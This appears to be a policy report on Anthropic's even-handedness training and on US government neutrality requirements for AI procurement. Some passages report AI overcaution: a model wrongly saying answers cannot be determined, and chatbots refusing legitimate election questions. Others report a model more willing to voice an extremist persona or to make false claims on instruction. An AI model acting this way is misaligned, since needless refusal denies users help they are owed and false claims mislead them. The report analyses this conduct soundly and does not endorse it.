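One possible side effect is too much caution. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test of stereotypes, describes two people and asks a question such as which of them was forgetful. In some versions the text doesn't say, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Anthropic reports that when the text did give the answer, Sonnet 5 was right 72.4 percent of the time, down from 88.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the drop came from Sonnet 5 saying that the answer couldn't be determined.

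Sonnet 5 also acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as its predecessor. Both changes could have come from training that rewarded it for not taking sides, which would resemble Phan and colleagues' finding that rewarding only an even tone makes a model hedge more. The next model, Opus 5, doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic found that it acknowledged opposing views much more often than Opus 4.8, yet its accuracy on the same kind of stereotype question rose from 72.1 to 81.6 percent. Anthropic doesn't attribute either result to political training.

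Safety results don't follow a consistent pattern either. Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, and it cooperated with misuse less than any other model in Anthropic's automated audit. Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5, but according to Anthropic, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when users presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to make false claims it judged relatively harmless. However, it misbehaved less overall in the audit.

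Neither the apparent spillover in Mythos 5.1 nor its apparent absence in Opus 5 is good evidence about the effects of even-handedness training. Successive Claude models differ in their training data and much else, so the political training may have had nothing to do with these changes.

### With and without the political training

Neither Anthropic's published results on even-handedness nor OpenAI's evaluation compares two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included the political traits. Anthropic compares new models with older ones, and the same model with and without the system prompt. OpenAI compares GPT-5 with earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways.

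The comparison with and without the system prompt is more useful because the model's weights stay the same. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60 percent of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm without the prompt and 94 percent with it. In conversations testing child safety, the figure rose from 84 to 100 percent. These results show no sign that the prompt as a whole makes Claude less safe. But the prompt also contains safety instructions, which probably explain the gains and could hide a small harmful effect of the political instructions.

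Anthropic could test the effect of its political instructions without any new training by deleting only those instructions and repeating all the tests. Testing the effect of the political traits would take more work, because the company would have to train a second copy of the model without them. It already keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safeguards, to test for dangerous abilities, and it could use a version without the political traits in a similar way. A smaller model might be enough for a first experiment.

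Claude is supposed to believe that it isn't its place to push people to challenge their perspectives on topics that "might involve biases," and such a test should pay particular attention to this trait. The restraint makes sense in a discussion of abortion, but a model that applied it too broadly might also fail to question a user's belief that a neighbor is controlling their thoughts. No published result shows that this happens with Claude. Graham and colleagues' prompts about delusions would be a good way to check, as long as both copies of the model answered them.

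Anthropic has rewarded politically neutral traits since early 2024, and according to its system cards, its later models still decline nearly all clearly harmful requests in several of its tests. For example, Opus 5 declined all 300 requests that broke the company's election rules and refused almost none of 300 legitimate ones. Training for even-handedness therefore doesn't inevitably produce a model with obvious, widespread misbehavior, at least when it is a small part of a much larger training program. That larger program may have corrected side effects of the political training before anyone measured them, so a company that added the same traits to a finished model couldn't count on the same result.

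## What does the US demand for ideologically neutral AI require of a model?

Anthropic chose Claude's politically neutral traits itself, but neutrality is now a condition of sale for companies that sell language models to the US government. President Trump set the condition in July 2025, and federal agencies have since been turning it into contract terms. Some terms cover what a vendor discloses, and others cover how the model answers. A vendor can hand over a document without changing the model, but a new prompt or more training may cause spillover by changing more than the vendor wants.

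### The two principles

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

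The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." A federal employee can therefore ask for the strongest case against a carbon tax and get a one-sided essay. "Readily accessible" seems to cover a slant that the vendor discloses, because the order directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On that reading, an agency could buy a chatbot whose maker openly describes it as conservative or progressive. But the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools," which suggests that the agency could not, and it does not resolve the conflict.

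The ban applies only to judgments that a developer encodes "intentionally." A vendor could therefore argue that it does not cover a political lean that a model picked up in pretraining, or spillover such as the harsher views on criminal justice that GPT-4.1 acquired from right-leaning economics answers. The vendor could not defend a false answer about vaccines this way, because the truth-seeking principle applies whatever the developer intended.

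### The government's case, and Gemini

The government mainly argues that ideological goals make models less accurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, says the aim is to protect Americans from biased answers driven by ideologies like DEI "at the cost of accuracy." In the order, the government concedes that it should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but holds that it must not buy models that sacrifice truth to an agenda. This is a reasonable position for a buyer, since an agency that uses a chatbot to explain tax forms has no reason to want one that promotes either party.

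The order's first example describes a major model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images because its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. The order names no company, but the model is evidently Google's Gemini. Google also blamed its own tuning for the false images, so the episode supports the government's claim that steering can damage accuracy.

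Google's case also suggests that the government's remedy could go wrong. Google tuned its model to correct a bias, and a vendor that retunes a model to satisfy the order would be making the same sort of correction in the opposite political direction.

The order's other two examples are weaker evidence about accuracy. One model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements while accepting the same request for other groups, which is unequal treatment but not a factual error. Another said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral judgment, though one few people of any party would share.

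### What vendors have to disclose

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, 120 days to write guidance. OMB's director issued it three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the order's two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI."

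The requirements cover any language model an agency buys, with some exceptions. Agencies don't have to apply them to models available under a free, open-source license. They don't have to apply them to national security systems either, though Vought encourages them to. New solicitations must include the requirements. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract.

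Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, materials that help people use the model properly, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers mostly offer these already.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, as a chatbot for the public might. The longer list includes:

- the system prompt, especially its instructions for questions where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
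- training steps that affect factual accuracy
- the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block
- the results and methods of bias evaluations, for which Vought's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics
- scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one

The last item would apply to a model trained under Chinese content rules. Read literally, it also applies to changes a developer made for California or Colorado. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

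Agencies should make the disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, which lets them terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. Under the order, the vendor first gets "a reasonable period to cure," so one bad answer is not enough to end a contract. If the agency then terminates the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

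Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter from May, is one civilian agency's version. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The first objection is serious because developers' own bias scores can differ greatly from those of outside testers. An agency that receives only a vendor's favorable results can't tell which tests the vendor left out.

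### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, began stressing neutrality well before OMB explained what evidence to request. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that when GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its purchasing schedule in August 2025, one of its commissioners said the agency was focused on models that offered "freedom from ideological bias."

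GSA wrote three drafts of a contract clause imposing this requirement. The March 2026 version required vendors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The stricter June version required them to "ensure" compliance. It also listed ways a vendor might introduce bias, including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts.

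The final clause, issued on September 28, drops most of this, including the express ban on partisan judgments. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the replacement as a single obligation for vendors to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. The clause also requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty.

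However, GSA kept considerable power to act on political grounds. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If the government terminates an order for cause, the vendor is liable for removal costs of up to 25 percent of that order.

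The clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It applies where a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its existing regulations, which lets the agency use the clause before completing a formal rule. GSA has yet to complete that rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

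### The Pentagon's 15 business days

The Pentagon followed with a memo dated October 20, 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the memo calls compliance with the order and OMB's memorandum mandatory but gives purchasing officials templates they can adapt to each system's risk. One template is for choosing which documents to request, one for soliciting bids and one for the contract.

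Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may have violated the principles, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The guidance also requires subcontractors to comply and makes compliance a material term of the contract, so the department can act against a vendor that fails to take required corrective action. There is no departmentwide deadline for adopting the templates.

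Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a harder line in a memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for purchases. A commentator in the same piece asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to prioritize.

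### The FTC proposal for consumer products

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would cover companies that market AI systems to any customer, not just the federal government. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would explain how the FTC applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which already bans deceptive business practices.

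The commission reasons that consumers expect a chatbot to try to be accurate and to do what they ask, so a company deceives them if it secretly configures the chatbot to serve some other objective. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists ideological goals among these objectives, along with avoiding controversial topics and limiting the company's legal exposure. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that result from the technology's limits, do not count as deception in themselves.

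A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. This standard is stricter than OMB's. A system prompt filed with a contracting officer could satisfy an agency, but few members of the public would ever see it.

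There is little evidence for the problem the FTC describes. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. The FTC asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of AI systems being subverted "for ideological ends," so the comments may provide better evidence.

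The documents are at different stages:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | July 23, 2025 | In force |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | December 11, 2025 | In force; lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise |
| GSA clause | September 28, 2026 | In effect since October 19; formal rulemaking to follow |
| Pentagon guidance | October 20, 2026 | Issued, with no departmentwide deadline |
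| FTC policy statement | July 1, 2026 | Proposed; comments closed July 31, and no final version by the end of August |

### Disclosure, prompt or retraining?

The order requires OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply, so none of these documents specifies a method for each duty. The following division of duties by method is inferred from the experiments and the deployed cases.

| Duty | Likely means | Reason |
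|---|---|---|
| Supply policies, model documents and a channel for complaints | Disclosure | The duty doesn't concern the model's answers |
| Reveal political judgments built in on purpose | Disclosure | The order expressly permits this |
| Avoid unrequested opinions and present several views | Often a system prompt | Changes to Grok's prompt moved many of its political answers |
| Acknowledge uncertainty | A system prompt, then retraining if that fails | An instruction can ask for caveats, but the model may not know where they belong |
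| Remove censorship stored in the weights | Retraining | DeepSeek's R1 censored answers even outside DeepSeek's own app |
| Answer factual questions accurately | Retraining or access to reliable sources | An instruction can't supply knowledge that the model lacks |

A vendor may be able to satisfy the order's neutrality principle by disclosing a model's political judgments, but the truth-seeking principle has no similar exception for false statements. An owner who trained a model to deny that humans are warming the planet would violate the truth-seeking principle even after disclosing it.

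Disclosing the system prompt would also fail to reveal behavior that the prompt did not request, such as Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. An agency would have found those searches only by asking the chatbot questions and watching what it looked up.

The tested model may also differ from the one employees use. OMB's longer list includes tools that let an agency add its own instructions to the vendor's. If those instructions change the model's politics, the vendor's evaluation no longer applies to the deployed system, and it is unclear who should fix a violation.

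### Could deadlines encourage hurried fixes?

If a Pentagon official notifies a vendor about a slanted answer on immigration, fifteen business days is ample time to rewrite a system prompt or fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples, but perhaps not to do a broader retraining with a full set of safety tests. The easiest repairs are therefore the kinds that caused trouble for Grok (a prompt change) and for GPT-4.1 (fine-tuning, in experiments).

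It is an inference that deadlines will push vendors toward hurried fixes with untested side effects. No published case appears to show a vendor doing this to satisfy a federal contract. The Pentagon's 15-day deadline is also for a response, not a finished repair, according to MeriTalk's account. A vendor might reply that the answer was accurate, that the user had asked for one side, or that a correction will take two months. GSA's right to suspend a model without specifying for how long could create more pressure than the Pentagon's deadline, especially for a company with many federal customers.

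Careful vendors also have reasons to resist a quick fix. A fix that made the model less accurate would breach the truth-seeking principle, and a vendor whose model began praising Hitler would lose far more than one contract. But the rules don't specifically require vendors to look for such effects before release, and a vendor would have to look in order to find them.

### Do the rules ask for tests of side effects?

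OMB's memorandum does not require vendors to test whether a correction has changed the model's other behavior, and the published accounts of the GSA clause and the Pentagon guidance don't mention such a requirement. The closest equivalent is the bias and accuracy evaluations that an agency can request. These could reveal some damage, but only if the vendor reruns them after the correction and includes subjects outside the complaint.

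Vought says in a footnote that agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to a model under contract. A revised system prompt or a fine-tuned version might not count as a new component. Even if it did, the vendor could describe the change in an updated disclosure without measuring its effects.

GSA's right to test for "safety" and "other factors" lets the government check for spillover itself. To do so, officials would need to keep the earlier version of a model, or record its answers to questions well beyond the complaint, and then compare its answers with the corrected version's.

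An agency could request this without a new executive order, because OMB's memorandum already lets agencies ask for evaluation results and for tools that compare answers across models. A contract could require the vendor to report both sets of scores whenever it changes a model in response to a neutrality complaint. This would make corrections slower and more expensive, so an agency might require the full set of tests only for fine-tuning and a shorter set for prompt changes.

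### Neutrality by refusal

A vendor can also avoid partisan answers by having its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The chatbot on America.gov, a US government website, stopped answering some election questions soon after its launch, though it is unclear why, or whether the neutrality rules played any part. Such refusals can reduce political risk, but they also make a chatbot less useful. A voter may need to know a registration deadline, for example, and that question has a correct answer that favors neither party.

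These refusals would improve a model's score on a test that counts slanted answers, and training that rewards only an even tone would reward them too. OMB's optional measures of helpfulness could reveal the problem if an agency requests them and the test includes questions about elections.

The FTC's proposal, by contrast, treats undisclosed avoidance of controversial topics as a form of steering, so a company that had its consumer chatbot refuse election questions would need to tell users this clearly. A brief notice that the chatbot doesn't discuss elections, with a link to an official source, might be enough, and it would also help voters.

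### What companies say they can't promise

Companies argue that they can't guarantee a model's neutrality because its answers vary. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports on more than 75 comments about the June draft. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its software platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's "probabilistic AI system." The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors in such roles generally can't guarantee that a model is neutral.

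If a chatbot gave a slanted answer to one political question in a thousand, and federal employees asked it 20,000 political questions a month, they would see about 20 slanted answers a month. The vendor could keep receiving notices about a model that is balanced on 99.9 percent of political questions. A maximum rate of slanted answers would be more realistic, but OMB's memorandum doesn't set one, and different tests would produce different rates for the same model.

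GSA's change from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" addresses much of this objection, because a vendor can show its efforts even when some answers go wrong. The weaker wording also makes enforcement harder, since a company whose model is persistently slanted can point to the same efforts.

Resellers have a stronger complaint than developers. A company that only resells GPT-5.5 can change the system prompt but not OpenAI's training. In its memorandum, OMB accepts that such vendors may have less information and control, and tells agencies to take this into account.

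### Who decides what counts as ideological?

"Ideological content" has no settled meaning, so officials will have to interpret it. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, which covers the March draft, warned that a company's tests for demographic bias might be treated as prohibited ideology. It also noted that the government could assess models with secret benchmarks. Secrecy keeps models from learning the test in advance, but a vendor that fails can't check whether the test was slanted.

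*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports warmer reactions to the final clause. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles," a requirement she considers technically and contractually unworkable. Vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for rejecting companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the clause leaves officials a little room to compel vendors to act, though less than the drafts did.

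The FTC proposal raises the same worry about facts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) objects that the proposal would make the commission a judge of accuracy. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the draft misunderstands how developers build AI systems. On this view, no chatbot is unsteered and accurate by default, because every developer has to train toward some idea of a good answer.

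The order's text gives critics reason for concern. It names only one ideology, DEI, and its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both and disagree about some of the findings. A model asked about discrimination in hiring would have to discuss that research to be truthful, but an official could object that it had incorporated a forbidden concept. The exception for judgments that a user prompts would probably protect the answer if the user had mentioned systemic racism, but it is less clear that it would if the model had raised it first.

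A progressive administration could name nationalism or free-market economics as the example of a dogma and leave the rest of the order unchanged. A fair test of the rules is whether their supporters would accept them if the other party enforced them. Officials of either party would have less room to define neutrality as agreement with themselves if the test questions were published, written by people from both parties, and scored under a public standard.
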